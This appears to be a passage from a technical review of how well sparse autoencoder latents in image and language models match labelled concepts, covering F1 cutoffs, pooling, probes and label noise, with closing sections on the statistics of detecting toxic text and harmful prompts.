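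*Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods*, a 2024 thesis that uses the same algorithm, reports that the labels in some activation ranges were mostly colours and backgrounds, and were the same for most units. These labels do little to distinguish one unit from another. But the thesis also masked one range at a time to test whether the network uses only the top activations. Masking the highest range changed the network's predictions about as much as masking the others.

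Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured the same thing image by image. They set each unit of the network ResNet-50 to zero in turn and recorded how much accuracy and loss changed on each of 50,000 ImageNet photographs. They then added up the changes, starting with the images that activated the unit most:

| Images included, strongest first | Share of the unit's total effect, all layers | Last group of layers |
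|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| 2% | 10.2% | 13.6% |
| 10% | 31.4% | 39.4% |
| 50% | 77.5% | 84.6% |

Per image, strong activations have more effect than weak ones, but most of the total effect comes from activations outside the top 10%. A unit can also respond to different things at different activation levels. Unit 136 in the last group of layers responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. Unit 140 responds to birds at all levels, but the kind of bird changes. A high cutoff would give unit 136 a good F1 for skiing but miss its response to dog-like animals, while a cutoff at zero would give it a poor F1 for both.

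Language models have such units too. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) found that, in the Llama neurons most relevant to a news topic, activations for different topics fall into largely separate ranges. In the least relevant neurons, the ranges overlapped heavily, so no choice of range would help tell the topics apart.

All of these studies concern ordinary units, and the results shouldn't carry over to SAE latents unchanged. A latent is at zero on most inputs, and setting it to zero there does nothing, so all of its effect comes from the inputs on which it is on. Within those inputs, though, the strong activations are still the more consistent ones. Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026), in *Beyond the Hard Budget*, trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents on the outputs of several image models. For each latent, they found the ImageNet class that activated it most often and measured the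 share of its activations that came from that class. This is the latent's precision for the class at a cutoff of zero. They then repeated the calculation with each activation weighted by its strength:

| Active latents per image | CLIP, precision at zero | CLIP, weighted | ViT, precision at zero | ViT, weighted | Limit at the mean firing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.220 | 0.290 | 0.244 | 0.417 | 0.256 |
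| 64 | 0.150 | 0.226 | 0.127 | 0.312 | 0.128 |
| 128 | 0.103 | 0.167 | 0.065 | 0.224 | 0.064 |

CLIP is trained on images with their captions, and the ViT is trained to classify images. The weighted figures are higher in every row, so a cutoff above zero would probably raise precision but lower recall.

The last column, which the study doesn't report, explains much of the decline down the table. When 32 of the 8,192 latents are active on each image, the average latent is active on 195 of the 50,000 test images. Each class has only 50 images, so a latent that is active that often can't have a precision above 0.256. With 128 active latents per image, the limit is 0.064. Latents that are active less often than average can have higher precision, which is how the CLIP averages exceed the limit in the last two rows. ImageNet classes are also narrow, so even a latent that was active only on dogs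 would have low precision here, because its activations would be spread over many breeds.

### Bird attributes and everyday objects

Klotz and colleagues ran the full matching test on SAEs for two image models, CLIP and DINOv2. DINOv2 learned from images without captions or labels. Each model summarises a photograph in one vector, so each latent has one activation per image, and the labels apply to whole images. They trained TopK, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and JumpReLU SAEs, with dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 latents.

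The concepts came from two datasets. CUB contains photographs of 200 bird species, labelled with 312 attributes such as "has bill shape: cone" and "has breast pattern: striped". COCO contains everyday scenes, labelled with 80 kinds of object. Each score below is the mean best F1 with the cutoff at zero, minus that of an untrained SAE of the same size.

The best dictionary size depended on the dataset and on the SAE type. With CLIP, the scores changed as follows:

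| SAE type | CUB | COCO |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | highest at 512 latents, then falls | stable or still rising in large dictionaries |
| Matryoshka | highest at 256, then falls | stable or still rising in large dictionaries |
| TopK | rises to 2,048, falls at 4,096 | rises, then levels off |
| JumpReLU | dips at 256, then rises to 4,096 for groups of latents, but slowly falls for single latents | rises, levels off at about 2,048 |

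With DINOv2, single latents did poorly on CUB at every dictionary size, but groups of up to three latents did much better. The COCO results were similar for both image models, except that JumpReLU SAEs with 128 or 256 latents scored close to zero with DINOv2.

Every SAE on CLIP scored well below a probe trained for each concept on the same vectors. The vectors therefore contain information about the attributes that no single latent or small group of latents captures. The size of the gap is less certain. The untrained score has been subtracted from the SAE scores, and if it has not been subtracted from the probe's score, the plots exaggerate the gap. Klotz and colleagues also trained the probe with labels before converting its output to yes/no answers, whereas they used a cutoff of zero for the latents.

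COCO scores were notably higher than CUB scores. Klotz and colleagues attribute this to COCO having fewer concepts, which are also less alike. For example, an umbrella and a giraffe have less in common than a striped breast and a striped belly. Their results from a standard image classifier, which they trained on each dataset's labels to check edited images, support this explanation. Its average F1 per concept was 0.62 on COCO but only 0.42 on CUB. The classifier learned directly from the labelled images, so its difficulty with CUB has nothing to do with SAEs.

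Those two figures are useful as a scale, but they aren't upper limits. For a calibrated probability, the cutoff that maximizes F1 is half the best achievable F1, so if the classifier used a cutoff of 0.5 for every attribute, that was probably too high for many of them. In that case, a separate cutoff for each attribute would have raised its score on CUB.

### Thirty-two latents for thirty-two attributes

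All the SAEs in the main comparison except JumpReLU had 32 active latents per image. Klotz and colleagues chose this number because it is the average number of attributes on a CUB image. F1 compares one latent with one attribute across many images, so the latent's firing rate has to match the attribute's base rate. Having 32 active latents per image doesn't ensure this, because the firing rate also depends on the size of the dictionary.

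With 32 of 312 attributes on the average image, the mean base rate is 10.3%. The mean firing rate is 32 divided by the number of latents. Applying the firing-rate ceiling to these averages gives:

| Latents | Mean firing rate | Highest F1 for an average attribute |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 25% | 0.58 |
| 256 | 12.5% | 0.90 |
| 512 | 6.3% | 0.76 |
| 1,024 | 3.1% | 0.47 |
| 2,048 | 1.6% | 0.26 |
| 4,096 | 0.8% | 0.14 |

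The two rates are equal at 312 latents, the number of attributes. Matryoshka and BatchTopK SAEs scored highest on CUB at 256 and 512 latents, where the ceiling is highest. The lower ceiling in larger dictionaries may partly explain why their scores declined there. It can't fully explain the decline, because TopK SAEs have the same mean firing rates and improved up to 2,048 latents. TopK latents may differ more in how often they fire, which would leave some of them firing often enough to match an attribute. Klotz and colleagues suggest instead that the BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs overfitted to a small dataset, because their reconstruction error on new CUB images grew with dictionary size.

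The same arithmetic would put the best dictionary size higher for COCO. If an average COCO image contained three of the 80 kinds of object, the mean base rate would be 3.8%, and a dictionary of about 850 latents with 32 active would have the same mean firing rate. For most SAEs, the COCO scores levelled off at around 512 to 1,024 latents, which fits this estimate, but the estimate depends on the assumption of three objects per image.

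Klotz and colleagues also varied the number of active latents directly. They trained TopK SAEs with 1,024 latents on CLIP vectors, with 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 latents active per image. On CUB, the scores were highest at 16 and 32 and fell sharply above that. On COCO, they were stable up to 32 and then fell.

The firing-rate ceiling would predict a rise on CUB, not a fall. With 128 active latents, an average latent is on for 12.5% of images and could reach an F1 of 0.90, compared with 0.47 at 32. The extra activations must therefore have fallen mostly on images without the attribute, as they did on ImageNet classes and on synthetic data. Subtracting the untrained SAE's score may also explain part of the fall. A latent unrelated to an average attribute has an expected F1 of 0.05 at a firing rate of 3.1% and 0.11 at 12.5%, so an untrained SAE with more active latents has a higher baseline score.

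The sweep gives little support for matching the number of active latents to the number of labels per image. COCO images have far fewer labels than CUB images, yet 32 active latents worked as well as 8 on COCO. Photographs contain many unlabelled features, including background, lighting and pose, and the SAE needs latents for these too. Using 16 or 32 active latents worked well on both datasets.

### Groups of latents and edited images

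Klotz and colleagues recommend choosing groups of latents by F0.5, so that each member adds few false positives. On both datasets, groups of three chosen this way tended to score highest. The selection method matters more than the group size. For Matryoshka SAEs on COCO, taking the ten latents with the best individual F1 scores beat an untrained SAE by only 0.08 for SAEs with 256 latents and 0.16 for those with 2,048. Choosing each new latent to cover what the group still missed raised these margins to 0.34 and 0.40.

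Klotz and colleagues also edited one attribute or object at a time in a photograph and checked whether the matched latents switched on or off. For TopK SAEs on CUB with CLIP, F1 scores rose as the dictionary grew, but the latents' response to the edits fell sharply.

### Wrong labels and ambiguous ones

Klotz and colleagues checked the matches by examining the four images that most strongly activated the latents matched to a concept. For "giraffe", all four images were correct in every case they show. Other concepts had several different problems, only some of which were errors in the labels.

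All four birds for the striped breast pattern appeared to match it, but one was clearly mislabelled, so F1 counted a correct detection as a false positive. The orange upperparts attribute is harder to judge. All four birds had orange plumage, but the three with a negative label had it on the underside. If the annotators applied the definition correctly, the latents detect orange in general and should get a low F1. But the border between upperparts and underparts isn't always obvious in a photograph, and Klotz and colleagues suspect that annotators were inconsistent about it.

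None of the four images matched to purple underparts showed the attribute. Klotz and colleagues attribute this to its rarity, which makes the SAE unlikely to learn a latent for it. A chance match is also more likely for a rare attribute. In COCO, the top four images for the latent matched to "sports ball" were all tennis scenes, one of which neither showed a ball nor carried the label. That latent responds to tennis, so relabelling the balls would not make it a ball detector.

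Four images per concept can show that errors exist but not how common they are. If the errors are random, the formula given earlier for label errors in both directions shows what a perfect latent would score:

| Share of labels that are wrong | Base rate 10% | Base rate 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| 5% | 0.79 | 0.28 |
| 10% | 0.64 | 0.15 |

The first column is close to an average CUB attribute. If a few percent of the labels were wrong, such an attribute could still reach a fairly high F1 score, but a rare one such as purple underparts would lose most of its score. A mean over all 312 attributes mixes the two cases. CUB has a confidence score for each label, so a researcher could repeat the matching using only the high-confidence labels and see how much the F1 scores rise. However, attributes that are easy for people to label in an image are probably also easier to detect with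 the latents.

The probe's F1 is a better reference here than a perfect score of 1, because the same bad labels lower it too. Random errors affect both the probe and the latents, but systematic errors can favour the probe, which may learn where the annotators tended to draw the line between upperparts and underparts. The latents can't learn this because they were trained without the labels.

Label errors can't explain every low score, though. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, matched latents to the classes of Imagenette, ten ImageNet classes chosen because they are easy to tell apart. A simple classifier separated the tench, a fish, from the other nine classes with fewer errors than it made for any other class. Yet in one ReLU SAE, the latent that best matched the tench had an F1 of only 0.446. If tenches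 made up a tenth of the images and the latent was on for all of them, it was on for about 35% of all images.

It therefore probably activated too often. Zhang and colleagues combined latents in the opposite way to Klotz and colleagues, counting a group as on only when *all* of its members were on. Each added latent can remove false positives but may also remove true ones. With five latents, the F1 for tench rose to 0.768. Because they set every cutoff at zero, it isn't clear how much of this gain a higher cutoff on the first latent would have achieved alone.

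Whether to require all latents in a group to be on, or just any one of them, depends on how sparse the SAE is. In very sparse SAEs, each latent tends to cover a different part of the class, so requiring all of them quickly lowers recall. In denser SAEs, each latent is broad, and requiring several to be on together narrows the match. Zhang and colleagues found a rank correlation of about 0.8 between the number of active latents per input and the number of latents needed for the best score. They tested 15 concepts, ten of them Imagenette classes. Combining latents gave the best ReLU result for 13 concepts, but for 12 of the 15, the highest score from either SAE type came from a single TopK latent.

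## Tests on text classification datasets

Most labelled text has one label for the whole passage, such as whether a film review is positive or a forum comment is toxic. An SAE for a language model gives every latent an activation on each token, so a 300-token review has 300 activations per latent but only one label.

### From tokens to passages

Before setting a cutoff, a researcher has to turn a latent's token activations into one number for the passage. This step, called pooling, has three common versions.

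Last-token pooling keeps only the activation on the final token. Most language models process text from left to right, so only the final token's activations can depend on the whole passage. But a latent for refunds that activates on the word "refund" in the middle of a complaint will often be inactive on the final token.

Mean pooling averages the activations over all tokens, which dilutes a brief mention in a long text. One token with an activation of 3 gives a mean of 0.15 in a passage of 20 tokens. A passage of 300 tokens needs fifteen such tokens to reach the same mean.

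Maximum pooling keeps the largest activation, so one token with a high activation is enough to pass the cutoff, wherever it occurs. At a cutoff of zero, mean and maximum pooling give the same yes/no answer for an SAE latent. Its activations are never negative, so the mean and maximum are both above zero exactly when the latent is active on at least one token. At higher cutoffs, the two methods can give different answers.

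The drawback of maximum pooling, mentioned earlier, is that false positives accumulate as passages get longer. Suppose a latent is on for 30% of the tokens that express a concept and for 0.1% of all other tokens. One passage in ten contains the concept, always in three of its tokens. If the latent's activations on different tokens are independent, the scores depend on length as follows:

| Tokens per passage | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision | F1 |
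|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.66 | 0.02 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| 200 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| 1,000 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

Recall for single tokens is 0.30, but the latent has three chances to activate in each passage with the concept, which raises recall to 0.66 in short passages. Recall rises further in long passages because the latent also activates on unrelated words. At 1,000 tokens, about a quarter of the correct detections come only from these stray activations. They tend to cluster in real text, so precision would fall more slowly than in the table.

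### Detecting concepts from the strongest tokens

Goldberg and colleagues compared these poolings on three text datasets. PERSUADE has 8,868 student essays, with labels for counterclaims and rebuttals. El Capitan has 2,232 customer reviews of a version of Apple's desktop operating system, with labels for nine topics. GoEmotions has 5,427 Reddit comments, with labels for 14 emotions. The researchers had GPT-4o add neutral sentences around the Reddit comments so they would know which tokens carried the emotion.

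For each concept, they trained a probe on token activations and took its highest score in each validation passage. They then chose the model layer and the cutoff that gave the best F1 on those passages, and measured F1 on a test set. The other poolings got the same tuning, so the comparison doesn't favour the maximum. They repeated the test with pretrained SAEs for Gemma, keeping for each concept the latent with the best validation F1. The table gives the average test F1, with common concepts counting for more:

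| Dataset | Probe, last token | Probe, mean | Probe, maximum | SAE latent, last token | SAE latent, mean | SAE latent, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PERSUADE | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| El Capitan | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| GoEmotions | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

The probes in the table read activations from Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, so the gap between probes and latents also reflects a difference between models. For these probes, the best alternative to the maximum was a separate probe trained on the average activation vector of each passage. It scored 0.55, 0.58 and 0.35 on the three datasets, 0.09 to 0.12 below the maximum. The maximum had the highest F1 in 47 of 48 combinations of model, kind of concept vector and dataset, across six text and image datasets. On a separate set of sarcastic tweets with generated context,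 it had the highest F1 in only one of eight combinations. Goldberg and colleagues suspect that the generated text caused this, but they haven't established it.

The main results use the cutoff with the best validation F1, which requires only passage labels. In the percentile sweep described earlier, F1 peaked for most probes when only the top 5 to 10% of the concept's tokens passed the cutoff. Using 10% for every concept still beat the strongest alternative on seven of eight datasets, so the percentage doesn't need careful tuning. But finding the top 10% of a concept's tokens requires token labels, which most text classification datasets lack.

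For SAE latents, the mean and the maximum perform almost equally well on every dataset, including the three image datasets. Sparsity probably explains much of this. If a latent is active on only one or two tokens in a typical passage, its mean is roughly its maximum divided by the passage length, so ranking passages of similar length by either one gives nearly the same order.

The last-token scores on GoEmotions are low partly because about three quarters of the comments end in the added neutral text, where a latent for joy should not be active.

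The PERSUADE scores for SAE latents look better than they are. With a cutoff tuned for F1, even a useless detector scores roughly 2p / (1 + p), where p is the base rate, the same as a detector that always fires. The activation on a randomly chosen token scored 0.40 on PERSUADE, which matches a base rate of 25%. If the true base rate is close to that, the best latents' 0.43 is very weak evidence that they detect counterclaims or rebuttals.

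### Logistic regression on one latent

A researcher can avoid setting a cutoff by hand. In 2024, researchers at OpenAI introduced such a test in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. They collected 61 datasets with yes/no labels, for properties such as sentiment or the language of a text. For each dataset, they fitted a logistic regression with a single input to every latent:

P(concept present) = σ(wz + b)

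Here z is the latent's value, w and b are fitted numbers, and σ is the function 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. The score for one input is the cross-entropy loss, which is −log P if the concept is present and −log(1 − P) if it is absent. They averaged this loss over the dataset and kept the latent with the lowest average.

The fit replaces the cutoff with a curve. The curve crosses a probability of one half at z = −b/w, which looks like a natural cutoff but is often a poor one for F1. The latent used earlier to show the effect of base rates, with a recall of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.01, makes this clear. Treating it as simply on or off gives:

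| Base rate | Probability when on | Probability when off | Loss | Loss from always predicting the base rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.62 |

At a base rate of 0.01, the concept has a probability of only 0.48 when the latent is on. Predicting "present" only when the probability is above 0.5 would therefore never predict the concept, and the F1 would be zero. Under the rule from Lipton and colleagues, the best cutoff is half the best F1, or 0.31. Since 0.48 is above that cutoff, the concept is predicted whenever the latent is on, which gives an F1 of 0.62.

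The loss is also nine times lower in the second row, although F1 is worse, because a rare concept is easy to predict on average. A loss therefore can't be converted to an F1 score. Losses on datasets with different base rates also aren't comparable unless one subtracts from each the loss that always predicting the base rate would give. Cross-entropy depends on how confident each prediction is, whereas F1 only counts right and wrong answers.

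This test accepts some latents that an F1 match would reject. The weight w can be negative, so a latent that is on when the concept is *absent* can get the best score. OpenAI's version also uses each latent's value from before the step that sets most latents to zero, so a latent can score well because of differences between inputs on which it is off. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) also used these earlier values for probes on about 1,000 latents, because keeping only 64 active latents per token discards some information. That makes sense for building a monitor, but it makes a match weaker evidence that the latent is on when the concept is present.

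*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* reports that the best latents had lower losses than the best single coordinates of the model's activations, and that TopK SAEs generally did better than ReLU SAEs. For GPT-4, the losses fell throughout SAE training, even though it used no labels. The main limitation the paper gives is that the test relies on strong assumptions about which concepts are natural. *SPARC* (2025), which applies the test to image labels, explicitly makes one such assumption, that each labelled attribute corresponds to an isolated latent direction.

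### Probes on 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, asked whether SAE latents help in training a classifier on a model's activations. They assembled 113 datasets with yes/no labels, on subjects including the sport an athlete plays, whether a headline made the front page, and whether one sentence follows from another. Most of their results use Gemma-2-9B's activations at the last token of each text.

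Their SAE probes are logistic regressions on the k latents whose mean activations differ most between the two classes in the training data. They tried values of k from 1 to 512 and used 16 and 128 for the main comparisons. They compared these probes with five kinds of classifier trained on the raw activations, including logistic regression and small neural networks.

Kantamneni and colleagues scored each classifier by AUC, which requires no cutoff but can be high for a rare concept even when F1 is low. To measure what SAEs add, they selected the method with the best validation AUC on each dataset, then compared the test AUC with and without SAE probes among the options. With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, an SAE probe was selected on 14 of the 113 datasets. Including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test AUC, so some of those validation wins were evidently luck.

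Adding latents to the probe helped on almost every dataset, usually in small steps. The best single latent therefore rarely holds all the relevant information in the dictionary, which is a reason to expect imperfect matches. The additional latents may detect other things that correlate with the label, so these gains don't show that the labelled concept is spread over hundreds of latents.

### Changing the class balance and flipping labels

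In one experiment, Kantamneni and colleagues tested 19 shares of positives from 5% to 95%, using the same share in training and test data. SAE probes gave no meaningful improvement at any share. The results show how well the probes learn from unbalanced data, but they reveal little about how F1 changes with the base rate, because the experiment measured AUC. AUC compares positives with negatives in pairs, so changing their proportions in the test set doesn't change its expected value. A base rate of 5% is also high for many concepts people want to monitor.

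In another experiment, the researchers randomly flipped up to half of the training labels and kept the test labels correct. Flipped validation labels are a poor guide to the best method, so they directly compared a single SAE probe, which used 128 latents, to logistic regression on the raw activations. The SAE probe did worse on average, and it performed worse as more labels were wrong.

That result concerns a probe with 128 weights to fit. Finding one matching latent should be less sensitive to this kind of noise. If the classes are balanced and a share e of the labels flips, the expected difference in a latent's mean activation between the two labelled groups is

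(1 − 2e) × (m₁ − m₀)

where m₁ and m₀ are its true means with and without the concept. With a quarter of the labels flipped, every latent's difference halves. The ranking of latents by mean difference stays the same in expectation, though small samples may still scramble it. The F1 of the best latent would suffer much more if the test labels were noisy too, as they are in most matching studies.

One of the 113 datasets, CoLA, has real label errors. It contains grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models judge 1,000 of them. The majority verdict disagreed with 25% of the official labels, while native speakers had disagreed with 13% in an earlier check. A single latent that activates on ungrammatical text had an AUC of 0.76 against the official labels. On the sentences where the official label and the majority verdict differed, this latent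 was more accurate than both the SAE probe with 128 latents and the probe on raw activations.

Part of that advantage comes from how the sentences were selected. A classifier that reproduced the official labels perfectly would get all of these sentences wrong, while random guessing would get half right. A single latent can't learn the annotators' errors as well as a larger probe can, which helps it on these sentences. Over all sentences, both probes did about as well as the latent, which roughly matched the official labels.

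### What the best single latents detect

Kantamneni and colleagues also looked for the best single latent for each dataset among 128 candidates, then had GPT-4o describe what activated it. The table shows some of the results:

| Label in the dataset | Description of the best latent | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Text contains "living room" | living rooms and parlours | 0.999 |
| Place is in Italy | names of researchers and scientific authors | 0.989 |
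| News is fake | conspiracy theories and secretive organisations | 0.968 |
| Athlete plays basketball | basketball teams, players and terms | 0.943 |
| Message is spam | text messaging | 0.907 |
| Historical figure is male | references to women | 0.892 |
| Question is about belief states | status or condition in technical or medical contexts | 0.638 |

The latent for women has a negative weight. It separates the classes well, but the usual F1 test would rate it a poor detector of "male". In the Italian example, the description is probably wrong, since there is no obvious reason why a latent for scientific authors would pick out places in Italy.

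Some latents score highly for reasons unrelated to the concept. One latent, which GPT-4o described as responding to mathematical and programming notation, had an AUC of about 0.99 for three different categories of news article. Kantamneni and colleagues attribute this to text length, which differed between the two classes. Another latent distinguished ChatGPT text from human text with an AUC of 0.82, although it responds mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The activations came from the last token, and the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop, while the human texts more often ended in a space.

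Both of these false matches would also have scored well on a held-out set from the same source. Checking whether the same latent matches unrelated labels would have revealed the first, and reading the last tokens would have revealed the second. Probes on raw activations can use the same shortcuts, so a high probe score doesn't guarantee that the dataset tests the intended concept either.

The living-room latent detects its label in English, but its AUC fell to 0.64 when Kantamneni and colleagues translated the test texts into French. "The English phrase 'living room'" would be a more accurate label, but testing on the original dataset couldn't have shown this.

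The comparison between SAE probes and probes on raw activations depends on how much of the text each probe uses. When both used only the last token, SAE probes beat the alternatives on 2.2% of datasets. This rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes used each latent's maximum over the text, while the raw-activation probes still used only the last token. It fell to 8.7% when Kantamneni and colleagues also allowed raw-activation probes that learn which tokens to weight most. These percentages fit one, nine and four wins out of 46 datasets, so the exact figures are uncertain. The SAE probes most likely gained more from using the whole text than from the latents themselves.

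They also repeated the pooled test with each latent reduced to on or off at an activation of 1, a cutoff that an earlier study had found helpful. The probes did worse than with the full activation strengths. Using the same cutoff for every latent ignores differences in scale between them, so a cutoff tuned for each latent might do better.

### Toxic text and harmful requests

In practice, a latent for toxic or dangerous text would have to detect a few bad passages among many harmless ones, but the test sets usually contain equal numbers of both.

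*Qwen-Scope* (2026) detects toxic text directly from the SAE latents of two open language models in Alibaba's Qwen family. It labels a text toxic if any of 1, 2, 5 or 10 chosen latents is above zero on any token, which amounts to maximum pooling with a cutoff of zero. For each language, the latents were chosen using 2,000 toxic and 2,000 clean texts and tested on 500 of each. On English, the best F1 was above 0.90 for both models, and using more than a few latents added little. These scores are slightly optimistic because they are the best across layers and numbers of latents on the test set itself.

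The study ranks latents by the share of toxic texts on which they are on minus the share of clean texts. This is recall minus the false-positive rate, and it gives both kinds of error the same importance whatever the base rate. Two latents with the same rank can perform very differently in use:

| Recall | False-positive rate | Difference | F1 at base rate 0.5 | F1 at base rate 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
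| 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The latent that would be nearly useless on text where 1% is toxic even has the higher balanced F1. The reported 0.90 is just as ambiguous, because at a base rate of 1%, a detector with that balanced F1 could have an F1 anywhere from 0.08, if its errors are all false positives, to 0.90, if they are all misses.

The toxicity latents were less tied to English than the living-room latent. Latents chosen on English text also worked well in many other languages, especially in the larger model. The latents most related to toxicity overlapped more between European languages than between distant ones, so a monitor for several languages would still need to be tested in each one.

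Tests on harmful requests usually combine many latents, so their scores don't show whether one latent would be enough. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) trains classifiers for malicious prompts on the 131,072 latents of an SAE, read at the last token of the user's message. Its main classifier uses raw activations from a different layer, so a gap in scores between it and the SAE classifiers would not be due to the SAE alone.

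*Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses 900 harmful and 900 benign prompts and a probe with a penalty that sets many of the latents' weights to zero. It sets the cutoff so that at most 5% of benign validation prompts score above it, rather than choosing the cutoff by F1. The same rule would work for a single latent, and it has the advantage that the cutoff doesn't depend on how many harmful prompts the dataset contains. The study also keeps near-duplicates and altered versions of a prompt in the same data split.

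A false-positive rate of 5% is far too high when harmful requests are rare. If one prompt in a thousand were harmful, even a detector that caught all of them would have a precision of 0.02. Raising the precision to 0.5 would require a false-positive rate of about 0.1%, and 900 benign prompts are too few to set such a strict cutoff.
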